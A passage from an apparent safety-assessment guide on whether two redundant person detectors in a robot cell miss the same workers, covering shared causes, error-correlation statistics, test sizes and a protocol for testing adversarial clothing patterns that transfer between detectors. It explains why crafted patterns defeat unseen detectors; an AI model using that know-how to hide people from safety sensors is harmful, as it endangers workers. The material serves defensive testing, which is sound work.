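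Engineers can use this result as a goal when they choose a second channel, but it does not give them a number to assume. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 27 programs and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. *Modelling software design diversity* calls the negative case contrived and says there is currently no way to justify assuming it for a real system. The review also warns that if method B is much less reliable overall than method A, a pair with one version from each can be worse than two versions made with A, even when the methods are very different.

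The two networks in the robot cell probably fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because both depend on visible light and their developers may have made many of the same choices.

### What two detectors have in common

Shared training data is the most obvious candidate for the cause. Labelling millions of images is expensive, so teams often start with the same public collections. If these contain hardly anyone crouching beside a machine, neither network learns much about that posture. Different collections help only if they have different gaps, and two sets of street photographs could both lack factory workers.

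Labelling rules can create a gap in the training data even where the photographs exist. If the instructions tell annotators to leave out anyone who is more than three-quarters hidden, those people count as background, and training penalises any network that correctly responds to a pair of legs behind a machine. Both detectors then learn to suppress that response. Label errors have the same effect and are common. *Accelerating deep neural networks for efficient scene understanding in automotive cyber-physical systems* (2021) reports that, in 64 test images, half of the apparent detector errors were objects that the detector had located, but whose labels were missing or whose boxes did not match.

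Most developers also download a pretrained backbone, the part of the network that converts pixels into features such as edges, textures and shapes, and train the later layers for their own task. If the backbone barely distinguishes a grey overall from a grey machine panel, the later layers get little information for telling them apart. Two detectors with the same backbone may therefore miss the same worker, even if their developers trained the later layers on different photographs.

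Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, such as mirrored, cropped or darkened ones. Many teams mirror images from left to right but rarely turn them on their side, because few people in ordinary photographs are lying down. Two detectors trained this way may therefore both miss a worker who has collapsed on the floor.

Image resolution limits what a detector can find, however it is trained. Suppose both cameras produce images 3,840 pixels wide and both computers shrink them to 640 to save time. A visible shoulder 48 pixels wide becomes 8 pixels wide before either network receives it. *Detect2Rank* (2014) combined three detectors of an earlier generation and found that all three mostly missed small objects, so combining them did not improve detection of those objects. Modern networks make better use of few pixels, but they cannot recover detail lost when the image was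 shrunk.

The cameras' viewpoint also matters. Placing them on opposite walls helps if a pallet hides someone from one side. But if both cameras hang near the ceiling, both networks have to recognise a person from a bent back and the top of a helmet, which look little like their training images if most of those were taken at eye level.

The written definition of a person may be the easiest shared cause to overlook. If both teams received a requirement to detect "persons standing or walking in the zone", both may have ignored a technician who reaches in with one arm. Each detector would then meet its specification even if it missed an arm within the robot's reach. Knight and Leveson carefully corrected their specification before the experiment and did not blame it for the common faults they described, so in their case a sound specification did not prevent coincident failures.

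Some misses come from small differences between images rather than from any of these causes. In *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022), several well-known detectors were tested on images that looked almost the same, and up to 17% of detections were inconsistent on average. A detector might find a woman in one frame and miss her in the next. A second camera, or the next frame, therefore has a good chance of catching a person missed this way.

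Software researchers have found a similar effect. *Modelling software design diversity* describes an experiment by Ammann and Knight, who slightly altered inputs that had made the 27 programs fail. The probability that a program failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Two camera angles should therefore help a great deal with some misses and hardly at all with others, such as a worker who stays crouched in a dark corner.

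### Why crafted patterns transfer

A crafted input is a harder test of independence, because an attacker searches for an image that makes a detector fail. A simplified case shows why such an image can also defeat a detector that the attacker has never seen. Suppose that each detector calculates its person score by multiplying every pixel value by a fixed weight and adding up the products. Write the image as a list of numbers x, and the two lists of weights as a and b:

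Score A = a · x

Score B = b · x

The attacker knows only A and can change the image by an amount δ whose overall size is at most ε. Score A falls fastest if δ points in exactly the opposite direction to a:

δ = −ε × a ÷ |a|

Here |a| is the length of a. This change lowers score A by ε|a|. Its effect on score B is

b · δ = −ε × (a · b) ÷ |a| = −ε|b| cos φ

where φ is the angle between a and b. An attacker who knew B could have lowered its score by ε|b|. The transferred pattern therefore does the fraction cos φ of the damage that a direct attack would do.

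Real networks have no single list of fixed weights, but for small changes the gradient plays the same role. It gives the strength and direction of each pixel value's effect on the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the cosine rule in this more general form. Suppose detector B gives a worker a score of 0.62, the threshold is 0.5, and a direct attack would lower the score by 0.40. A pattern crafted against A needs to lower it by just over 0.12, so it succeeds if the cosine is greater than about 0.3.

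Such a value would almost never arise by chance. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers, and two unrelated directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of around 0.001. With a cosine that small, the worker's score would fall by only about 0.0004. If patterns regularly transfer between two detectors, the detectors' gradients must have something in common.

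Demontis and colleagues tested the cosine rule on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. In the digit tests, they trained the target and the attacker's substitute on separate samples of 5,900 images each, and repeated this ten times. Attacks transferred better between models with better-aligned gradients. Attacks also did more damage to models with large gradients, so a detector whose score changes little when pixels change has some protection from both direct and transferred attacks. These experiments support the rule but do not explain why separately trained networks have aligned gradients.

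One explanation is that networks learn the same useful patterns, including some that people don't use. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, summarise a hypothesis of this kind by Ilyas and colleagues. Training rewards any feature that helps to predict the label, including subtle regularities that hold across the dataset but are easy to disrupt with small, targeted changes. In photographs of people, a faint texture in clothing might be such a feature. If both networks rely on that texture, a pattern that disrupts it affects both.

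Wiedeman and Wang looked for this kind of overlap in pairs of networks they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. They varied the distance between the two networks' weights and found that it had no relation to how well attacks transferred. However, the networks' late-layer features were strongly correlated. One network's features were nearly a linear transformation of the other's, so scaling, mixing and shifting the features of one network would approximate those of the other.

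The correlation could have been a coincidence, so the researchers trained new pairs with an additional penalty for correlated features. Attacks then transferred considerably less often, across several attack methods and two types of network, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The benefit shrank as the attacks became stronger. This is the best causal evidence for any of these explanations, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the effect change. But they used digits and other small images, and a detector that searches a factory scene for people may behave differently.

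### What similarity scores can reveal

Even if shared features cause transfer, an assessor would struggle to predict it by comparing two networks' internals instead of running attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks whose features look different because the second network's features are a linear transformation of the first's. The second network's final weights reverse the transformation, so both networks give the same output for every image. Any change to an image that defeats one therefore defeats the other.

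The researchers also trained ten networks with the same architecture that differed only in their random starting values. Changes to the image transferred well between these networks, but changes inserted directly into one network's internal features mostly failed in the others. A pattern printed on a shirt reaches both detectors as pixels, so it is the kind of change that transferred. The maker of the robot cell therefore can't rely on differences between the two networks' internal values to show that the detectors are redundant.

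A better measure should ignore differences that do not affect the output. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) comes closer, because it compares which images each network represents similarly. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, calculated CKA scores for many standard image classifiers. The scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57 and averaged 0.45. For certain types of attack, a statistical model could predict transfer success with more than 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data. The study gives no CKA score below which an assessor could call two networks independent.

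Attempts to make networks safer can also make them more similar. Adversarial training adds crafted images to the training data so that a network learns to resist them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that patterns crafted against adversarially trained networks transferred better to other networks. The patterns probably transfer better because adversarially trained networks rely more on general shapes, which other networks also use. In one example, an adversarially trained network responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responded mainly to local texture. This comparison illustrates the explanation, but the experiment with decorrelated features tests it more directly. Adversarial training of both detectors may make each harder to attack directly, but an assessor should not assume that it will make their remaining failures more independent.

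The newest work, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), looked for claims on which two language models agree but are both wrong, the counterpart of a joint miss by two detectors. The researchers trained a small classifier on the models' internal activity to rank claims by how likely they were to be shared errors. Among the top 10%, between 31% and 48% were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% of randomly selected claims. The useful signals came from each model separately, and analysing the two models' activity jointly added nothing essential.

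A similar monitor inside each person detector might flag a doubtful "floor empty" result even when both detectors agree. This would need testing on detectors before anyone relied on it. Even among language models, a monitor trained on other data found only 38% of the shared errors in one dataset, down from 78%.

### A list of shared causes for the assessor

In their university lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen recommend looking for coupling factors by listing everything redundant items have in common, from design and software to maintenance staff and location. The table below does this for two person detectors. An assessor should treat "unknown" as "shared" until the maker provides evidence otherwise, because the teams may not know what their suppliers used.

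Shared test images, like shared training images, can lead two detectors to fail on the same inputs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing and correction make each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. If two teams adjust their detectors until both pass the same test, both detectors may still fail on any scene missing from that test.

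The entries can also affect each other. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) models a car with two different sensors, using invented but realistic figures. Dense traffic impairs one sensor directly and hides objects from the other, so a single cause affects both channels. In another of the paper's examples, a camera misses fewer objects in bright scenes, mainly because bright scenes tend to occur in good weather. Brightening every image raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, whereas shifting images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

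The same confusion could arise in the robot cell if the night shift has both dim light and more repair work under the conveyor. Comparing night with day would not show which of the two causes the misses. The assessor can find out by asking one person to hold the same posture while someone switches the lamps on and off.

| Possible shared cause | Evidence to request | Scene that could expose it | Shared? (yes, no, unknown) |
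|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Names and versions of all collections, with counts of unusual postures | Worker crouching beside a pallet | |
| Labelling rules | Instructions to annotators, including limits on size and visibility | Only the legs visible behind a machine | |
| Pretrained backbone | Name, version and origin of the starting weights | Overalls the same colour as the machine | |
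| Augmentation | List of image alterations and their ranges | Worker lying on the floor | |
| Image resolution | Camera resolution and network input size | Partly hidden worker in the farthest corner | |
| Camera viewpoint | Mounting heights and angles, in the cell and in the training images | Worker bending over, viewed from above | |
| Definition of a person | The requirement each team received | One arm reaching into the zone | |
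| Test images and thresholds | Test sets and the method each team used to choose its threshold | Images from the cell that neither team has used | |
| Light and surroundings | Lighting plan, reflective surfaces, sources of dust or steam | Night shift with one lamp switched off | |
| Work routines | Tasks that bring people into the zone, with their usual postures | Clearing a jam under the conveyor | |
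| Features open to crafted patterns | Training against crafted images, and any comparison of gradients | A pattern crafted against each detector and tried on the other | |
| Maintenance and updates | Who cleans, adjusts and updates each channel, and when | All of the above, repeated after a joint update | |

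## Measuring how often both detectors miss the same person

An assessor can use a list of shared causes to identify where two detectors might fail together, but measuring how often they do requires running both on the same people and counting how many both miss.

### Defining an occasion

An occasion is one approach by one person. It starts when the person enters the protected zone and ends at the last moment when a stop command would still halt the robot before contact. A detector that has not reported the person by then has missed the occasion, even if it reports the person in the next frame.

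Single frames are a poor unit for counting misses because one missed frame is usually harmless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car with a tracker, software that remembers detected objects from frame to frame. The tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash, so it takes fourteen missed frames in a row to cause harm. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) count whole encounters for a similar reason in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes BMW's safety method for a self-driving system. In their example, a sensor fails if it does not detect a pedestrian early enough for the car to stop.

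The assessor also needs an independent record of who was there, because a person whom both detectors miss appears in neither detector's log. Someone can watch the recordings, or a light curtain across the entrance can register each person.

Ordinary footage should cover all shifts and tasks in the proportions in which they occur. Hard scenes are rare in such footage, so the maker should also stage some, with the robot switched off. The staged scenes should cover combinations of conditions, because both detectors might find a crouching worker in good light and an upright one in bad light, yet miss a worker who crouches in bad light. Werling and colleagues simulated a sensor test with four factors whose true effects they knew. Changing one factor at a time took 100 trials and overlooked a factor that mattered only when another was high. Testing all 16 combinations six times each took 96 trials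 and found it. In the cell, the four factors could be posture, light, distance and how much of the body a machine hides.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 approaches, and both detectors ran with the software versions and thresholds they will have in the cell.

| | B misses | B detects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A detects | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
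| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The joint miss rate is 40 ÷ 10,000, or one person in 250. If the detectors' misses were independent and each detector's total stayed the same, both would miss the same person 0.6 times on average.

The conditional miss share, c, has two values here. Detector B misses 40% of the people A misses, and A misses 67% of the people B misses. An assessor should report both values and multiply the 40% by A's miss rate and the 67% by B's. Both products equal the joint miss rate, 0.4%.

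The error correlation, ρ, compares the joint miss rate J with the rate expected from unrelated misses:

ρ = (J − pA × pB) ÷ √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

Here pA and pB are the two miss rates. The table gives (0.004 − 0.00006) ÷ 0.00768, or about 0.51.

### From correlation to joint misses

The formula becomes simpler if both detectors have the same miss rate, p. Record each detector's result as 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. Each record then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The product of the two records is 1 only when both detectors miss, so its average is J, and the covariance is J − p². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives ρ:

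ρ = (J − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

Solving for J, and then dividing by p to get c, gives

J = p² + ρp(1 − p)

c = p + ρ(1 − p)

Error consistency measures how far two classifiers err on the same inputs beyond what chance would produce, and it equals ρ when both have the same error rate. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that error consistency also equals the share of answers one classifier would have to copy from the other, if it answered independently the rest of the time. Two detectors, A and B, with the same miss rate and a ρ of 0.6 therefore miss people together as often as if B copied A's verdict 60% of the time and decided independently otherwise.

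The table shows the effect for two detectors that each miss 1% of people.

| ρ | Both miss | c | Fewer misses than one detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 100 times |
| 0.02 | 1 in 3,356 | 3% | 34 times |
| 0.6 | 1 in 166 | 60% | 1.7 times |

Even a correlation of 0.02 roughly triples the number of joint misses when each detector misses 1% of people. The proportional increase is larger for better detectors. If each misses only 0.1% of people, independent misses would coincide once in a million occasions, but a ρ of 0.02 makes them coincide once in about 48,000, or 21 times as often. When misses are rare, c is almost equal to ρ, so the correlation must be below about 0.02 for a pair to meet the 2% that ISO 13849-1 assumes for hardware.

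When the detectors' miss rates differ, ρ can be misleadingly low. Suppose A misses 1% of people and B misses 0.1%, all of whom A also misses. Adding A to B then prevents no misses, yet ρ is only 0.31, the highest value possible with these miss rates. Klein and colleagues warn of the same limit for error consistency, which is always zero if one classifier makes no errors. The joint miss rate and both values of c do not have this limit.

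### How many misses are enough

To show that c is below 2%, an assessor collects people whom detector A missed and checks whether B missed them too. Suppose B detected all of them. If c were really 2%, the probability of n misses by A without a single joint miss would be 0.98ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 = 148.3

So 149 independent misses by one detector are needed. If that detector misses 0.1% of people, collecting that many misses will take about 149,000 entries. At 20 entries per shift and three shifts a day, that is almost seven years of recording.

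| Claim about c, at 95% confidence | Misses by one detector, none of them joint | Occasions at a miss rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5 | 5,000 |
| Below 10% | 29 | 29,000 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 149,000 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 299,000 |

A single joint miss raises the number of misses needed to support the 2% claim from 149 to 236. Even good pairs will often fail the test, because a pair with a true c of 1%, half the permitted value, has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 misses without a joint one.

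Disproving the claim takes much less testing. If c is 2%, the probability of three or more joint misses among 20 misses by A is below 1%. A maker who stages a few dozen approaches in the cell's dark corners could discover within a day that both detectors miss the same people there. The result would apply only to those scenes, but it would show where to improve the lighting or retrain the networks.

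Confidence intervals for ρ are wide too. Klein and colleagues simulated classifiers with a true error consistency of 0.5 and found that, even with 400 trials, the 95% interval spans about 0.2. The interval is wider for classifiers that are almost always right, and estimates from small samples tend to be too low. They recommend the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the recorded trials, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure each time. When they applied it to published comparisons, many reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant. For person detectors, the assessor should resample all the trials from a person or a day together, because repeated approaches by one worker resemble each other.

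### Does independence save testing?

Engineers would like to avoid this effort by testing each detector separately and multiplying the results. In the BMW example, three different sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect someone. Werling and colleagues estimate each miss probability as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2), so that a sensor with no misses yet is not assigned a probability of zero. If the misses are independent, the system fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Demonstrating this rate directly would take about 100,000 successful stops.

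The saving depends entirely on assuming independence, which Werling and colleagues do only for a first analysis. If the third sensor also missed half the people the second missed, the system would fail about once in 1,000 encounters, 90 times as often as under independence. The example has only three misses, far too few to distinguish these cases. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can hardly estimate the dependence from such rare failures.

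Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving*, worked through the same problem for road traffic. Germany had about one road death per 250 million kilometres in 2019. They calculated that directly testing a car's perception would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, after allowing for statistical confidence and for a public that expects machines to be much safer than people. At German wages, the labelling alone would cost over a trillion euros.

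Two independent networks would reduce the number of images to about 52 million, because each network would have to meet only a much weaker target. With a ρ of just 0.01, however, the number rises again to 37 billion. Evidence that ρ is low enough also requires data, and Gottschalk and colleagues showed that it takes about as much as the direct test. For zero observed joint failures, the direct test needs

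N ≥ −ln α ÷ p_tol

where p_tol is the tolerable joint failure rate and α is the accepted risk of wrongly passing the system. Showing that ρ is no larger than √p_tol needs approximately

N ≈ z² ÷ p_tol

where z² is a statistical factor between about 3 and 14, depending on the confidence required.

Suppose the target in the robot cell is one joint miss in a million occasions. A direct test would take about 3 million occasions without a joint miss. If the detectors were known to be independent, each would need only about 3,700 occasions without a miss. But gathering the evidence of independence would itself take around 3 million occasions, about as many as the direct test.

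### Why a passed independence test proves little

A chi-squared test compares the four counts in the two-by-two table with those expected if the misses were unrelated. It rejects independence if the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce. A maker might run the test, get no rejection, and present this as proof that the detectors are independent.

For a two-by-two table, the test statistic is N × ρ², where N is the number of occasions and ρ the measured correlation. At the usual 5% level, the test rejects independence if the statistic exceeds 3.84. With 2,000 occasions, a miss rate of 1% for each detector and a true ρ of 0.02, the statistic would typically be around 0.8. The test would therefore usually not reject independence, although the pair has three times as many joint misses as an independent one. The recordings would contain 0.6 joint misses on average, with a 55%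 chance of containing none.

The chi-squared approximation is also unreliable when an expected count is below about five, and here the expected number of joint misses is 0.2. Fisher's exact test works with small counts but cannot make up for a lack of data. An upper confidence limit on c is more informative. If A missed 20 people and B detected them all, the 95% upper limit on c would still be 14%. Werling and colleagues point out that statistics can never confirm that a factor has no influence, only that its influence is small compared with that of other factors.

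### Experiments with small image classifiers

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured error correlations between pairs of neural networks. These were small classifiers that choose one label for a whole image, not person detectors. The researchers used two standard datasets, the EMNIST letters (145,600 grey images of handwritten characters) and CIFAR10 (60,000 tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes).

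The two networks in a pair had the same or separate training images, the same or different architectures, and the same or different methods of setting their starting weights. The researchers trained ten pairs for each of the eight resulting configurations. Every network was trained on only half of the available images, so that pairs with shared images did not get more training data per network.

| Training images | ρ, EMNIST | Accuracy, EMNIST | ρ, CIFAR10 | Accuracy, CIFAR10 |
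|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same (four configurations) | 0.71 | about 91% | 0.73–0.74 | about 72% |
| Separate (four configurations) | 0.57–0.58 | about 90% | 0.65–0.66 | about 66% |

Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference, so one row can represent four configurations. Separate training images reduced the correlation noticeably, but chi-squared tests rejected independence in all eight configurations. The architectures were similar, though, since one network just had three layers of filters instead of two.

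Separate images helped less than the correlations suggest, because the networks also became less accurate. If both networks err equally often, the formula for J gives a joint error rate of about 6.5% on EMNIST with either shared or separate images. On CIFAR10, the rate rises from about 22% with shared images to about 26% with separate ones. A maker could therefore truthfully report a lower correlation for two networks that fail together just as often, or more often.

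The researchers then sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, ρ ranged from 0.23 to 0.45. In the most confident group it was close to 1, because the networks made few errors there and shared nearly all of them. Some of these shared errors may have been correct answers to wrongly labelled images. Even so, two detectors that both report an empty floor with high confidence may both be wrong.

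Gottschalk and colleagues next tried to remove the dependence during training by adding a penalty whenever one network was wrong and the other favoured the same wrong answer. With a very strong penalty, the correlation ρ on EMNIST fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from over 91% to about 72%. A moderate penalty worked better, lowering ρ to about 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%.

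With five networks, the chance that at least one was right was highest at an average correlation of 0.4. Pushing the correlation closer to zero made the group worse, partly because some of the networks became very inaccurate. The ordinary networks were right 92.45% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on only about 2.5 images in a million, but in the real groups this happened far more often.

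In a last experiment, each of five networks saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a toy version of several sensors. The average correlation was below 0.3 without any penalty, and adding the penalty brought no further benefit, but each network was much less accurate than those trained on flat images. This gives some support to placing cameras on opposite walls, but the experiment included no pallets or dark corners that could affect every view at once. Gottschalk and colleagues concluded from the lowest correlations they observed that redundancy could reduce the amount of test data by at most a factor of ten.

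### Newer measurements on object detectors

No study found so far reports joint misses for two person detectors that protect people from a machine. The closest recent work concerns driving.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared all 21 possible pairs of seven object detectors in a driving simulator. They measured the share of objects that both detectors in a pair got wrong, counting false alarms as well as misses. Their figures therefore do not give c, but they allow a similar calculation of the average share of one detector's errors that the other also makes.

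| Pair | Objects both got wrong | Share of one detector's errors that the other shares |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | about 77% |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 15.8% | about 69% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | about 45% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | about 36% |

YOLO is a family of fast detectors, and its members shared most of their errors. Pairs with different architectures generally shared fewer, whereas architecture had little effect on the image classifiers. The detectors' designs differ far more than those of the two classifiers, and their training may differ too. But choosing detectors from different families doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors, since SSD and YOLOv5n come from different families and had more errors in common than any other pair.

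Nagao and Machida also ran YOLOv8n on two simulated cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. The detector made errors in both views on 15.5% of objects, compared with 19.4% for one camera. The second camera therefore prevented about a fifth of the errors, roughly as many as a second YOLO model on the same camera did.

The closest published two-by-two table for people comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues' *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026). They ran one detector on camera images and another on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and checked which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects in recordings of real traffic. The percentages below are calculated from their counts, and the correlations from the formula for ρ.

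| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, any distance | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 0.31 |
| All objects, up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| All objects, 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| All objects, 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| All objects, over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All objects, any distance | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

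The lidar detector missed 64% of the pedestrians that the camera detector missed, and the camera detector missed 73% of those that the lidar detector missed. Much of this overlap comes from the high miss rates, since two detectors that failed independently at the same rates would both have missed 29% of pedestrians. The miss rates are much higher than a robot cell could tolerate, because the count includes distant and largely hidden people and because a detection in slightly the wrong place could count as a miss. Cao and colleagues also counted objects in individual frames rather than over a whole approach.

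The row for up to 10 metres is the most relevant to a robot cell, although it covers all objects, not just people. Its correlation of 0.16 is well below those of the image classifiers. If the same correlation held for two person detectors that each miss 0.1% of people, c would be about 16%, eight times the 2% assumed for hardware. The cell's two cameras have more in common than a camera and a lidar.

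The newest general-purpose models also share errors. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models that accept both images and text on locating items on a screen. When a second call to the same model checked the first, the two agreed on the same wrong point in 64% to 83% of the first call's errors. With a different model as the checker, this fell to between 29% and 48%. The samples were small, with only 23 errors for one model, and clicking on a screen is a very different task from detecting people. People and vision models share some errors too. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with distorted images, found an error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between human participants and vision models.

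### Which people detectors tend to miss

Studies of pedestrian detection show which conditions make people hard to detect, but usually don't report whether two detectors missed the same people. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), all the tested detectors missed pedestrians more often when something hid part of the body. The miss rate rose by an average of 21 percentage points when joints in the lower body were hidden, 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. People with their legs together, or seen from the side, were also harder to detect, while people with bent elbows were easier to detect.

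An operator standing still at a workbench, with a conveyor hiding everything below the waist, combines several of these conditions, so two detectors will probably tend to miss that person together. The study's data cannot show how often this happens.

Camera detectors also miss more people who are far away or appear small. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that camera detectors' misses depended more on distance and apparent size, while lidar detectors' misses depended more on a pedestrian's speed and other attributes. Two camera detectors are therefore likely to have trouble detecting the same small, distant person.

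The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested the automatic pedestrian braking of three cars at night. When the pedestrian wore reflective strips, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow down, while a Subaru stopped in all but one trial. The strips are supposed to make people easier to see, and many factories require them. Two manufacturers' systems failed on the same unusual appearance, so this is the kind of scene to stage in the robot cell. The trials tested complete braking systems, so they do not show whether the cameras, the software or something else was at fault.

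### Errors that distort the result

Consecutive frames are nearly identical. At 20 frames per second, a worker who crouches unseen for seven and a half seconds produces about 150 missed frames. Counting frames could make this one event look like the 149 independent misses needed for the 2% claim. As a rough rule for cars, Gottschalk and colleagues assumed that images are strongly correlated if the car has moved less than one metre and hardly correlated after ten. Most robot cells are smaller than ten metres, so each approach should count as one observation. Twenty approaches by the same person in the same clothes and light also provide less evidence than 20 by different people.

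An unrepresentative mix of scenes can distort the result even if every count is right. In the earlier example based on Eckhardt and Lee's model, 1% of scenes were hard, the pair missed one person in 400, and c was 42%. If the test footage came mainly from the day shift and had only a tenth as many hard scenes, the same pair would appear to miss about one person in 4,000, and c would appear to be 17%. The assessor should ask for separate tables for each posture, lighting condition and degree of occlusion, and weight them by how often the conditions occur in the cell. One overall figure is not enough, because the correlation can vary widely with conditions. In the traffic data, it more than triples between the nearest and the farthest objects.

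Label errors distort the estimate most when misses are rare. Annotators tend to overlook the same small or hidden people that the detectors miss, and a person without a label cannot be counted as a joint miss. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that careful relabelling reduced the share of missing objects by 50% in one well-known collection and by 72% in KITTI, a driving collection. Suppose the annotators had overlooked half of the 40 joint misses in the two-by-two table. The share of A's misses that B also missed would then appear to be 25% instead of 40%.

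The opposite mistake inflates c. If a label marks a jacket on a chair as a person, both detectors are right to ignore it, but the table records a joint miss. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) checked its own corrected pedestrian labels for KITTI and found no pedestrian in about 0.8% of the boxes examined. If a detector overlooks 0.1% of people, labels of that quality could produce eight false joint misses for every real miss by that detector. Someone should therefore look at the recording of every apparent joint miss. To find missing labels, a second person should also review a random sample of occasions that supposedly had nobody in the zone.

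The table holds only for the thresholds and software versions used in the test. If an engineer raises B's threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 to reduce false stops, B will miss the people whose scores lie between these values. Those are mostly the crouching and half-hidden workers whom A also finds difficult, so joint misses may rise faster than B's overall miss rate. New software also changes the counts. When Cao and colleagues replaced an older camera detector with stronger ones, the share of pedestrians that only the camera found rose from 6.4% to 13.7%.

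The maker can prepare for such changes by keeping the original recordings and the scores of all boxes, including those below the threshold. An engineer can then recalculate the table for any threshold without running the networks again, and can test each new software version on the recordings. Werling and colleagues reuse their sensor recordings in this way. They also recommend restricting developers' access to the validation data, so that nobody tunes a detector to those particular recordings.

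## Testing how far crafted patterns transfer between detectors

A transfer test measures how a shirt designed to defeat a detector affects the pair. Recordings of ordinary work show how often two detectors miss the same person, but nobody in them wears such a shirt. The source is the detector someone crafted the pattern against, and the target is a detector that wasn't used in the crafting. The test measures the pattern's effect once someone wears it into the cell, not how often anyone will do so.

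### Setting up the test

A specialist laboratory can supply the patterns, so the assessor does not need to know how to craft them. Suppose that volunteers make 200 approaches in each of five kinds of clothing. The robot is off, and both detectors run with the software and thresholds they will have in service. The results might look like this:

| Clothing | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
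| Ordinary work clothes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unoptimised pattern, same size and colours | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Pattern crafted against A | 150 | 60 | 54 |
| Pattern crafted against B | 90 | 160 | 84 |
| Pattern crafted against both | 130 | 136 | 118 |

The ordinary clothes give each detector's baseline miss rate. Without it, a detector that misses crouching volunteers anyway would seem vulnerable to the pattern. The unoptimised pattern controls for the effect of wearing any large print, which can hide the folds and outlines that help a detector recognise a person. Detector B misses 6% of people in the control garment and 30% in the garment crafted against detector A, so the crafting accounts for about 24 percentage points of B's miss rate.

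Transfer needs to be tested in both directions because an attacker can choose the more effective pattern. The pattern crafted against A causes 54 joint misses and the one crafted against B causes 84, so averaging the two would understate the risk.

The target's failure rate alone is not enough either. In the third row, B misses 60 people, but A detects six of them, so the robot would stop for those six. By contrast, the pattern in the last row, crafted against both detectors, causes the most joint misses (59% of approaches), although it defeats each detector less often than the pattern made for that detector alone.

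Collecting the 149 misses needed to support a c below 2% could take years of ordinary recordings. With a crafted pattern that makes A miss 75% of approaches, about 200 approaches are enough, but they would support the claim only for that pattern. Patterns differ in how well they work. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, attacked the recognition of vehicles from almost directly overhead. Among colour palettes that differed only in their hues, the success rate above the control ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. An assessor would therefore learn more from ten patterns with 20 approaches each than from 200 approaches with one pattern.

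Testers usually start with software that pastes the pattern onto people in recorded images, which is quick enough to screen many patterns. But cloth creases, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and a distant camera blurs fine detail. The final test should therefore use printed garments in the actual cell.

### Scoring a miss

Many published tests report mean average precision (mAP), a score that penalizes missed people, false boxes and badly placed boxes. A pattern can lower mAP without hiding anyone. For example, if it splits the box around a worker into three smaller ones, mAP falls, but any of the three might still stop the robot.

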